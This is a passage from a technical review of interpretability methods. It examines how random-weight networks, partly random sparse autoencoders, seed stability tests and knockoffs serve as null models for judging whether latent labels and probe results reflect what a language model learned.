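| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Simulation and detection scores change little when only the wording changes, but a new random draw from the same texts makes the scores for individual latents almost useless. Some of the variation between text collections may be real, because a latent can have a clearer function in code than in encyclopedia articles, but this can't explain the differences between random draws.

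The same study found that these four settings together affected scores more than the choice among three types of SAE did. This comparison is somewhat uneven because it combines four sources of variation and compares them with one, but in some cases a single setting affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia 160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. A small difference in score between two SAEs in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is easier to interpret.

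The values for fuzzing may be low because rewording a description changes its score a lot, or because scores differ so little between latents that even small changes from rewording outweigh those differences. Scores could be this similar if a cue makes the items easy for every latent.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several random draws and treating the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. This would catch much of the instability but, as Chen points out, not a cue that is present in every run. A scorer that ignored the descriptions and only counted marks would give each latent the same score whichever model wrote the description and however it was worded, so its intraclass correlation would be 1 for both settings.

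## Labels found in networks with random weights

Even on fair test items, a label can score highly for a component whose behaviour does not come from training. Researchers can check for this by running the same labelling method on a network with random weights. The scores are often similar to those for a trained network, although the labels tend to be simpler.

### Sentiment in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence. This produced two apparent findings, which are wrong for different reasons. One was the weak correlations with sentiment mentioned earlier, which a correction for multiple tests should remove.

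The other finding came from a probe that predicted from one layer's activations whether a sentence was positive or negative. It did better than guessing on sentences outside its training set. This result probably isn't luck, so a correction wouldn't remove it. A random network still turns the same word into a similar list of numbers each time, so the average over a sentence reflects which words it contains. The probe can then learn that sentences containing "awful" tend to be negative.

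The activations therefore contain information about sentiment, but it comes from the text, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment. A comparison with other random networks can expose that mistake, unlike a comparison with guessing.

### A test against 100 random networks

The study's appendix turns this comparison into a significance test. A researcher applies the same method to *B* random networks and calculates

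p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1).

The test is valid for any number *B* of random networks, but the lowest possible p-value is 0.048 when *B* is 20 and 0.0099 when *B* is 100. The study used 100 random networks for each of three probing tasks.

| Task | Trained network | Random networks | Layers that beat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | All weights random | None |
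| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | All weights random | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia 160M | All weights random except the embeddings | Final layers |

In the sentiment task, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and the test may have been too weak to confirm it. Each probe had 768 inputs but only 900 training sentences, so it could easily have fitted noise.

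The result for parts of speech needs similar caution. The word "the" can be identified as an article without any context, and this information survives a pass through random layers. The other layers of BERT may contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but not detectably more than random layers would pass on.

The random networks in the geography task kept their learned *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. From these alone, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The probe did somewhat better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. Pythia's trained layers seem to add geographical information, but if the probe had been compared only with guessing, the information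 already in the embeddings would also have been attributed to those layers. The size of the difference is more informative than the p-value, which couldn't have fallen below 0.0099 however large the difference was.

The study states that no "dead salmon artifacts" can remain if the null model randomises all the weights. This is slightly too strong, since a test with a cutoff of 0.05 still gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no real effect. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could work with 100, for example if three layers had the lowest p-value possible with that number.

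### Sparse autoencoders on random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for SAE latents. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a model with all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix;
- the same, but with the learned embeddings kept;
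- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control with the trained weights, in which random noise replaced the embeddings, with new noise each time a token occurred.

In the control, the network has no information about which word it is processing, so there should be nothing for a description to capture.

The study sampled 100 latents from each SAE, out of about 262,000 for the largest model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and graded them, mainly by fuzzing. The score is the probability that a correctly marked text ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

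The trained and random networks had similar scores in many settings, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues show this mostly in graphs, but they also publish details of two latents for each of eight layers of Pythia 6.9B. The table below summarises those 16 latents for each of four versions.

| Network | Average score | Latents scoring 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 10 of 16 |
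| Random, learned embeddings kept | 0.87 | 13 of 16 |
| Random, including the embeddings | 0.87 | 13 of 16 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0 of 16 |

If a score of 0.8 is enough to label a latent "explained", the base rate in this small sample is 63% and the null rate is 81%, so the label is no evidence that a latent reflects anything the network learned. The control still shows that the pipeline doesn't give high scores to everything. It also makes it less likely that cues in the fuzzing items explain the high scores, since the control's items came from the same software.

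But some individual scores are hard to believe. One latent in a random network activates on the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Llama's description of it, "polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946. The grader may have relied on the same letters being marked repeatedly, or the published page may pair the latent with the wrong description.

The trained and random networks had similar explanation scores. The SAEs also reconstructed their activations about equally well in many cases, and much better than those of the control. The networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained ones more than the networks before training did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because weights can change a lot in size during training, and the redrawn weights are as large as the trained ones.

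Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results for the two model sizes tested. In Pythia 1B, SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active latents per token were clearly worse at reconstruction, but their explanation scores were about as high as before. The score therefore seems insensitive both to the quality of the SAE and to whether the network was trained.

The comparison covers only one family of models and one collection of text. It uses five random seeds for Pythia 70M, but seems to use only one random network per scheme for the other models. By the formula above, one random network can't give a p-value below 0.5. Each version of Pythia 6.9B took about 70 hours on a high-end processor, so 20 random versions would take about 1,400 hours, compared with about 20 hours for Pythia 70M.

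### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the latents of random networks to be simpler. They tested this with *token entropy*, the entropy that LAPE uses to find language neurons, computed over tokens instead of languages.

Each token's weight is its share of the latent's total activation on the texts that activate the latent most. The entropy is zero for a latent that is active on a single token and ln 8, or 2.08, for one that is equally active on eight tokens. The published values are all below 1, even for latents that are active on many tokens, so Heap and colleagues probably rescaled them.

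In trained networks, token entropy rises with depth. In random networks it stays low, meaning that most latents at every layer respond to one or a few tokens. In the control it is high at every layer, because the latents have no consistent relation to tokens. The 16 published latents per network show the same pattern.

| Network | Average entropy, layers 0 to 12 | Average entropy, layers 16 to 28 | Latents with score of at least 0.8 and entropy of at least 0.4 |
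|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 4 |
| Random, learned embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Random, including the embeddings | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0 |

A high score combined with high entropy is more informative than either alone, because a latent that detects a single word can score high and a latent with no pattern at all can have high entropy. Four latents have both. One, in layer 16, is active on various numbers in postal addresses, and its description as numbers that serve as identifiers in formal documents scored 0.957. Another responds to the beginnings of surnames.

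If latents with both properties were equally common in the trained network and the two random ones, the probability that all four would come from the trained network would be about 0.009. This p-value is too low because the cutoffs come from the same 48 latents, although any entropy cutoff from 0.24 to 0.41 would select the same four. The larger samples of 100 latents per layer support the conclusion, since Heap and colleagues found latents with both high entropy and high scores only in the trained network. In the random networks, scores fell as entropy rose.

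This also helps explain why the difference is not visible in the average scores. In the trained network, the published latents score 0.92 on average in the first four of eight layers and 0.79 in the last four, as the latents become more varied and harder to describe. Scores in the random networks do not decline in this way. Someone who chose between networks by average score might therefore prefer the random one in the later layers.

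Token entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. It could be high for a latent that is active on every word starting with "br", which isn't an abstract feature, and low for a latent that represents a sophisticated concept, if that concept nearly always appears as the same word.

### Why random networks have describable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text is already sparse, in the sense that any passage contains only a few of the many possible words and topics, and that random layers preserve this structure. Suppose an embedding *x* is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary *D*:

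*x* = *Dz* + noise,

where most of the entries in *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise.

The list *z* is unchanged, so the result is still a sum of a few directions, now taken from the dictionary *WD*. An SAE can learn the new dictionary as easily as the old one. Real layers also contain steps that aren't matrix multiplications, so the algebra doesn't describe them exactly, but in a small simulation the structure remained after those steps.

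The other explanation is that random layers make activations sparser. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise. SAEs could describe the structured data with far fewer active latents than they needed for the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a small random network. Word embeddings and noise with the same mean and variance both became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network.

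Both effects could contribute, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more. But the second can't easily explain the high explanation scores alone. Sparsity that a layer creates from noise is unrelated to particular words, so a description in words would not predict it. The noise control's scores were near chance, which is consistent with this, although its layers had trained weights rather than random ones. High scores seem to require that a token enters the network in the same form each time.

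### True labels for a simple computation

Heap and colleagues point out, against their own framing, that a random network still performs some computation. If the network passes on which word it received, an SAE that finds a latent for that word has interpreted the network correctly. In layer 16 of one random network, for example, a latent is active almost only on "record". Its description, that the token "record" often refers to documents or achievements, scores 0.969.

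This objection is correct for the observational reading of a label. The null rate from a random network therefore estimates the share of labels that a network could receive without training, not the share of labels that are false.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A latent can be active on the word "record" in a trained network or a random one. But the claim that the model has learned to recognise achievements needs evidence that a random network wouldn't also produce. A high explanation score isn't enough, because latents in random networks can get one too. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores don't show whether SAEs find more in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing more.

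### Cases in which random networks do worse

According to Heap and colleagues, the explanation scores in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) effectively distinguished a trained single-layer transformer from a random one. This fits a trend in the Pythia models, where random versions of the 70M model scored relatively low and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. The scores are therefore least able to tell trained from random networks in the larger models, where researchers most need automatic labels.

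The reason for the trend is uncertain. Larger models also had larger SAEs, and Heap and colleagues speculate that the latents of larger SAEs are more specific and so easier to describe. But when they varied the SAE dictionary size eightfold in Pythia 160M, the networks stayed in the same order.

Chess is another exception. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its meaningful units, such as rare words, are sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept like a knight fork need not be. If so, a random network that only passes on its input would provide detectors for words but not for knight forks.

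Protein models are a good test of this idea because their tokens are amino acids and the interesting concepts are larger structures. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small protein model and on a copy with the values shuffled within each weight matrix. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. In the trained model, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept with an F1 score above 0.5. In the shuffled model, none did, but hundreds of latents closely tracked single amino acids.

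Simon and Zou tried fewer training settings for the shuffled model, but this is unlikely to explain a difference between thousands and zero. So random weights can be an informative null for SAE latents in a protein model, even though they produced no strong attention weights to compare when Vig and colleagues studied attention heads. The type of label also matters, because a fixed list of complex concepts excludes the single-token labels found in random networks, while a language model that writes its own descriptions will readily describe a single token.

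### Whether the same latents come back

Another way to tell the networks apart is to train the SAE again. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trains many SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the SAE's random starting weights. It calls a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a latent with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% do.

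In one layer of the trained GPT-2, roughly half of the latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply and most latents were unstable. This held over a wide range of cutoffs for what counts as a similar direction. One possible reason is that the SAE had fewer latents (16,384) than GPT-2 has tokens (about 50,000). If latents in a random network mostly detect single tokens, many tokens will have no latent in any given run, and which tokens these are can vary between runs.

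Gerasimov and colleagues also report that SAEs on the random network can achieve high detection scores, but these scores are weak evidence that the descriptions fit. As they describe the test, a grader judges 14 texts per latent, of which two are random and 12 come from samples that favour high activations. If all 12 activate the latent, a grader that always answers "yes" is right 86% of the time. The stability result doesn't depend on the detection scores.

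Stability doesn't prove that a label is correct either. The stable share also depends on the design of the SAE. One older design had a stable share of 81% on the same layer and was worse at reconstructing the activations.

### What each null model can test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build a null model for a network and recommends that researchers report which one they used. These null models preserve different properties of the network, so researchers can use them to answer different questions.

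| Null model | What it preserves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and text | Does the label require any training? |
| All weights random except the embeddings | Also what the network learned about single tokens | Do the trained layers add anything? |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained network | Does the label depend on this block? |
| Rotated activations | All the information in the layer | Does the label depend on these particular axes? |
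| Partly trained network | Architecture, text and early learning | When in training does the label appear? |
| Shuffled target labels | The trained network and the text | Is the score higher than chance fitting would give? |

Whether a null model is informative depends on the method being tested. The rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet's activations is a good test for single neurons, because each neuron corresponds to a fixed axis of the activation space. It is not a useful test for a linear probe, which can learn to undo the rotation and score just as well. An SAE trained from scratch on rotated activations should likewise find much the same latents, in rotated directions.

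The null models also differ in how much compute they need. If the researcher already has the probe or detector, rotating activations, randomising one block or shuffling the targets takes at most one run of the network over the text. A random network for SAE latents requires training a new SAE each time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses less compute by keeping the trained network and randomising part of the autoencoder, but this tests what the SAE learned rather than what the network learned.

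### Several explanations can pass the same test

A label can beat all of these null models even when several other labels fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this is the deeper problem. It calls a question about a network *identifiable* if the evidence singles out one answer, and argues that most common questions in interpretability are not identifiable. Many descriptions can fit the same observations, which mainly affects probes and SAEs, and several mechanisms can each be sufficient for the same behaviour, which mainly affects ablation.

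The study illustrates the second case with a tiny network. The input *X* is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, both copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1, so it always equals *X*. To find which components produce the output, a researcher tests each candidate set by fixing all other components at 0.

| Components kept | Ordinary inputs | *X* = 0, A forced to 1 | *X* = 0, B forced to 1 |
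|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | correct | correct | correct |
| A only | correct | correct | wrong |
| B only | correct | wrong | correct |
| Neither | wrong when *X* = 1 | wrong | wrong |

An answer is correct if the reduced network gives the same output as the full one. On ordinary inputs, three of the four answers are perfect. Preferring the smallest set doesn't settle the choice, because A alone and B alone are equally small and have the same role in the network. Disabling one component at a time would mislead in the opposite direction, because the output would never change and neither component would appear to matter.

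Comparing against more random networks wouldn't settle the question either, because A alone and B alone would beat them by the same margin. Forcing a component to a value it wouldn't normally have does settle it, because only the set with both components then matches the full network every time. The researcher knows which interventions to try in this example, but finding them is an unsolved problem in a large network, where a backup component may become active only in some contexts. Until someone solves it, the study recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

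## Sparse autoencoders with random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fixes parts of the SAE at random values rather than randomising the language model. These partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several standard measures, so high scores on those measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. The results don't show that a trained SAE's latents are random, because every baseline in the study still trains a large part of the SAE.

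### Encoder, decoder and three baselines

An SAE has two halves. The *encoder* determines which latents are active. It has one direction per latent and measures how far the network's activations *x* point in that direction. The *decoder* has a second direction for each latent, which it multiplies by the latent's activation and adds to the reconstruction:

*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), reconstruction = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

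Here *z* is the list of latent activations, and *f* sets most of them to zero. For a latent labeled "legal language", the encoder determines which texts activate it, and the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

The study used three baselines, each trained with a different restriction. It measured how close two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

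| Baseline | Encoder directions | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Learned | Random |
| Frozen encoder | Random, with learned thresholds | Learned |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Learned | Learned, but with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a random starting direction |

Even the frozen decoder contains some information about the network, because the random directions used for the study's main results vary in the same way as real activations. In one SAE design, these directions explained 57% of the variance in the activations, while directions drawn uniformly explained 43%.

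The SAEs read activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Each has 32 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Training used 500 million tokens of web text. The two main designs were BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent. In the main comparisons, about 160 latents were active per token.

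### Which baseline matches which score

The study used four measures. The first is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains. The second, *sparse probing*, measures how accurately the best latent separates texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it; guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

The third measure, causal editing, replaces some of the latent activations for one word with those for another. If the words are "Paris" and "Tokyo", the model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others. The table shows all three measures for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three runs.

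| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The fourth measure is an explanation score. GPT-4o mini described 200 latents per SAE and then judged 100 texts for each, half of which activated the latent. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines, while the main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

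The headline figures come from different baselines. The 0.69 for probing is from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing and 0.79 for reconstruction are from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder trails the SAE by 0.13 on probing with five latents, and the frozen decoder trails it by 0.17 on editing.

The study's explanation scores and its comparisons across sparsity levels are based on single runs. To measure how much scores vary between runs, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one trained SAE five times with different random seeds. With the 1,000 latents Chanin used, two single-run explanation scores had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. With 200 latents, the minimum would be about 0.036. The gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between the trained SAE and the baseline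 could therefore be noise, or it could be a real difference too small for single runs to detect reliably.

For each of the other measures, the study compared the trained SAE with five versions of the baselines across three layers and two designs, making 30 comparisons. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for editing. The study describes the non-significant results as roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons, but they make up 19 of 60, which is nearly a third.

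With three runs per version, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The probing scores varied enough between runs that the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 would have needed to be about 0.04 to reach significance. "Match" fairly describes the soft-frozen decoder's editing scores, which were not significantly worse in any of the six comparisons, but it is too strong for most of the other results.

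### Editing scores with little room to differ

The editing results from the other two layers are weak evidence about the quality of any SAE. On layer 19 of Gemma, all 12 versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE failed completely. It explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

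The way the score is calculated probably explains this. It averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that has no effect scores about one half. If a trained SAE scores only slightly more than that, a baseline can come close to it without doing anything useful. The trained SAE scored well above one half in only one of the three settings, layer 12 of Gemma, and there the frozen decoder fell well behind.

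### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder has the best results of the three baselines, but it is a poor null model because its directions can learn a lot. Let *s* be a latent's random starting direction and *v* a useful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

*d* = 0.8*s* + 0.6*v*.

The length of *d* is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. Its cosine with *s* is 0.8, as the rule requires, and its cosine with *v* is 0.6. Layer 12 of Gemma has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions there typically have a cosine of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. The latent's cosine with a useful direction can therefore be about 29 times as large as a random direction's would typically be.

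The study reaches a different conclusion from another calculation. There is a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that an arbitrary feature lies within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions. The study infers that the baseline's good results must come from "vanishingly small adjustments" to nearly random directions. The calculation does show that no latent can closely match an arbitrary feature, but a partial match, with a cosine of 0.6, is still possible. A cosine of 0.8 also allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is not a vanishingly small adjustment.

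The study also tried stricter limits on BatchTopK. The strictest possible limit is a fully frozen decoder with uniformly random directions. The second column shows the highest cosine similarity a decoder direction can reach with a useful direction orthogonal to its starting direction.

| Minimum cosine with start | Possible cosine with useful direction | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing |
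|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen decoder) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The study correctly describes the probing and editing scores as largely stable from 0.80 to 0.95, but the editing score falls to 0.56 when the directions are completely fixed. This suggests that the soft-frozen decoder edits well because of the part of each direction that it learned.

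A partial match may be enough because a latent can compensate with a larger activation. If its cosine with the useful direction is 0.6, an activation 1.67 times as large adds the full amount of that direction. It also adds 1.33 times that amount in a random perpendicular direction, which is an error unless other latents cancel it. This would fit the results, since the soft-frozen decoder edits as well as the trained SAE but reconstructs the activations less accurately.

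The researchers chose the limit of 0.8 after observing that SAEs learn most of what they need for reconstruction early. After 5% of its training, most of a JumpReLU SAE's decoder directions were still close to their starting points, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. After 10%, the cosines with the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8, so by the same geometry those directions could already have had large learned parts. The published plots stop at that point, so they don't show how far the directions had moved by the end.

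### A label about activity needs a random encoder

Explanation scores and probing depend only on when a latent is active, so they measure the encoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which gave each latent another latent's direction. Chanin also built an SAE with a random encoder and a random decoder, using a threshold that kept the usual number of latents active.

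| SAE | Explanation score | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Trained, decoder shuffled | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Both halves random | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder had no detectable effect on the first two scores but ruined editing. A frozen decoder can therefore affect an explanation score only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learns during training. If latents trained with a frozen decoder are easy to describe, we can conclude that an encoder can learn describable patterns without a learned decoder, but not that random patterns are easy to describe.

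The frozen encoder is the appropriate null model for a label about when a latent is active. About 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7, so a label threshold of 0.7 would have a null rate of about 30%. Random encoders do this well partly because real activations are highly structured, so even a random direction will separate some kinds of text from others. Probing is also prone to chance matches because it picks the best of 73,728 latents, some of which will match a concept by chance, according to the study.

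The fully random SAE did clearly worse than the trained one on all three measures in the table. These measures can distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, but less reliably when one half of the SAE is trained. Chanin warns that a probing score of 0.744 could be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result without a measurement of the random SAE.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the study also created data with known ones. It drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated each sample by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. It then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8. This threshold is strict, since the closest of 3,200 random directions to a feature would typically have a cosine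 similarity of about 0.34.

In the more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered 297 features and JumpReLU recovered 225. TopK, which keeps the same number of latents active for every sample, recovered 43%.

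In an easier setting where all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them. BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered three each and still explained 67% of the variance, which is the clearest evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply correct features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed because of how they work or how the study trained them.

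The 9% figure overstates the failure for a typical sample, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Under the study's frequency distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. But automated labeling gives every latent a label, however rarely it is active, and in the BatchTopK SAE many of those labels would describe latents that match no true feature.

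It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. The synthetic samples have 20 active features in 100 dimensions, which makes them more crowded than real activations from Gemma, with about 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. The study argues that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because real features are correlated. Correlations probably do make it harder, but less crowding should make it easier. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs.

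On Gemma, frozen versions of TopK were competitive with the trained version, as was true of the other designs. The study concludes that TopK's advantage on the synthetic data is an artifact of that data's simplicity. But the study also argues that the measures used on Gemma can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, so similar scores on them don't establish that TopK failed to find them.

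### Similar scores and random features

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The version revised for the machine learning conference ICML concludes only that current measures can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion much better, because two SAEs can get the same score for reasons unrelated to the quality of their features.

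Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on satellite embeddings. Each embedding is a list of 64 numbers that summarises a 10-metre square of land. They counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each latent could detect. The share of latents that detected at most one group was 88% in the trained SAE and 89% in an SAE with a frozen random decoder. The original 64 numbers detected a median of 12 groups, so the latents seem far more specialised, but this apparent specialisation did not require a trained decoder.

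The measure mostly reflects how rarely the latents are active. To count as a detector, a latent that is usually inactive has to be active on at least 30% of a group's squares, but on average the latents were active on only 1.6% of all squares. Most latents therefore detected no group. The two SAEs did differ in reconstruction, with the trained one leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained and the frozen one 22%. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports a similar result for image models, where SAEs with random decoders reconstructed less accurately in every setting despite having more active latents.

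As the synthetic test showed, better reconstruction alone doesn't mean that the learned features are correct. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) provides more direct evidence, also from synthetic data with known features. It started another feature-finding algorithm from the decoder directions of a trained TopK SAE. On a score where 1 means a perfect match with the true features, the algorithm began at 0.87, compared with 0.30 when it started from random directions. The advantage was smaller for two other SAE designs.

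Trained SAEs also have an advantage on some practical tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained SAE with a random encoder that had the same number of latents and nearly the same average number of active latents. On biomedical matching tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher, on a scale where 1 means the correct match always ranks first. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because 11% of the random latents were never active in the sample used to set their threshold. Still, matching tasks like these can show a benefit of training that doesn't appear in some standard measures.

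A particular SAE may still not have learned reproducible directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that SAEs trained with little compute can appear fully trained, judging by reconstruction, while the similarity of their decoder directions between runs is barely higher than for random directions (within 1.5%). For SAEs like these, the label given to a decoder direction may no longer apply after another training run. Longer training may help, but only about half of the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied in one layer of GPT-2 were stable.

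## False discovery control for sentiment features

Comparisons with random networks and random SAEs test many labels at once. *Knockoffs* instead give each latent its own decoy. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used knockoffs to look for Pythia-70M latents that carry information about sentiment, and selected 129 of 512 at a target false discovery rate of 10%. This is fairly good evidence that many of the 512 latents carry such information. It doesn't support the paper's stronger claims that at most 10% of the 129 are false positives and that the other 75% of the latents are noise.

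### How to build a knockoff

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but it carries no information about the sentiment label beyond what the originals already carry. Formally, a set of knockoffs must meet two conditions:

1. If any latents trade places with their copies, the joint distribution of all originals and copies stays the same.
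2. Once the originals are known, the copies are independent of the label. A program can ensure this by building them without looking at the labels.

A latent's knockoff can still correlate with sentiment. If one latent responds to "awful" and another to "terrible", the knockoff of the first will correlate with the second, and so with negative reviews. This makes a knockoff a fairer control than a latent whose values have been shuffled between sentences. Shuffling destroys these correlations, so a useless latent that often fires alongside an informative one could score higher than its shuffled copy.

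Enkhbayar built the copies from a Gaussian model of the latents. If *X* holds the latents' activations with their averages subtracted and Σ is their covariance matrix, the copies are

*X̃* = *X*(*I* − Σ⁻¹*S*) + noise, where the noise has covariance 2*S* − *S*Σ⁻¹*S*.

Here *S* is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries all equal *s*. The covariance between a latent and its own copy is the latent's variance minus *s*, so a larger *s* makes the latent easier to tell apart from its copy. But *s* can't exceed twice the variance in the direction in which the latents vary least. Two latents with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have a variance of only 0.1 in that direction, so *s* is at most 0.2, and each latent has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own copy. Because all latents share *s*, a single pair of near-duplicates can make every copy resemble its original. This makes informative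 latents harder to find but doesn't add false ones.

### From 512 latents to 129

The SAE has 32,768 latents and takes layer 3 activations as input. Enkhbayar ran it on 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. This selection didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it leaves 98% of the latents untested.

Enkhbayar then fitted one classifier to all 512 originals and all 512 copies. The classifier predicts sentiment from a weighted sum, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. A latent's score is

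*W* = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|.

If the original has a weight of 0.40 and the copy 0.05, *W* is 0.35. A latent that adds nothing is interchangeable with its copy, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents at or below −*t* therefore estimates how many useless latents have scores of *t* or more. The procedure picks the lowest threshold *t* that satisfies

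(1 + number of latents with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of latents with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*,

where *q* is the target FDR. The added 1 makes the estimate slightly cautious. It also means that at *q* = 0.1 the procedure selects either at least ten latents or none, since 1/9 is already above 10%.

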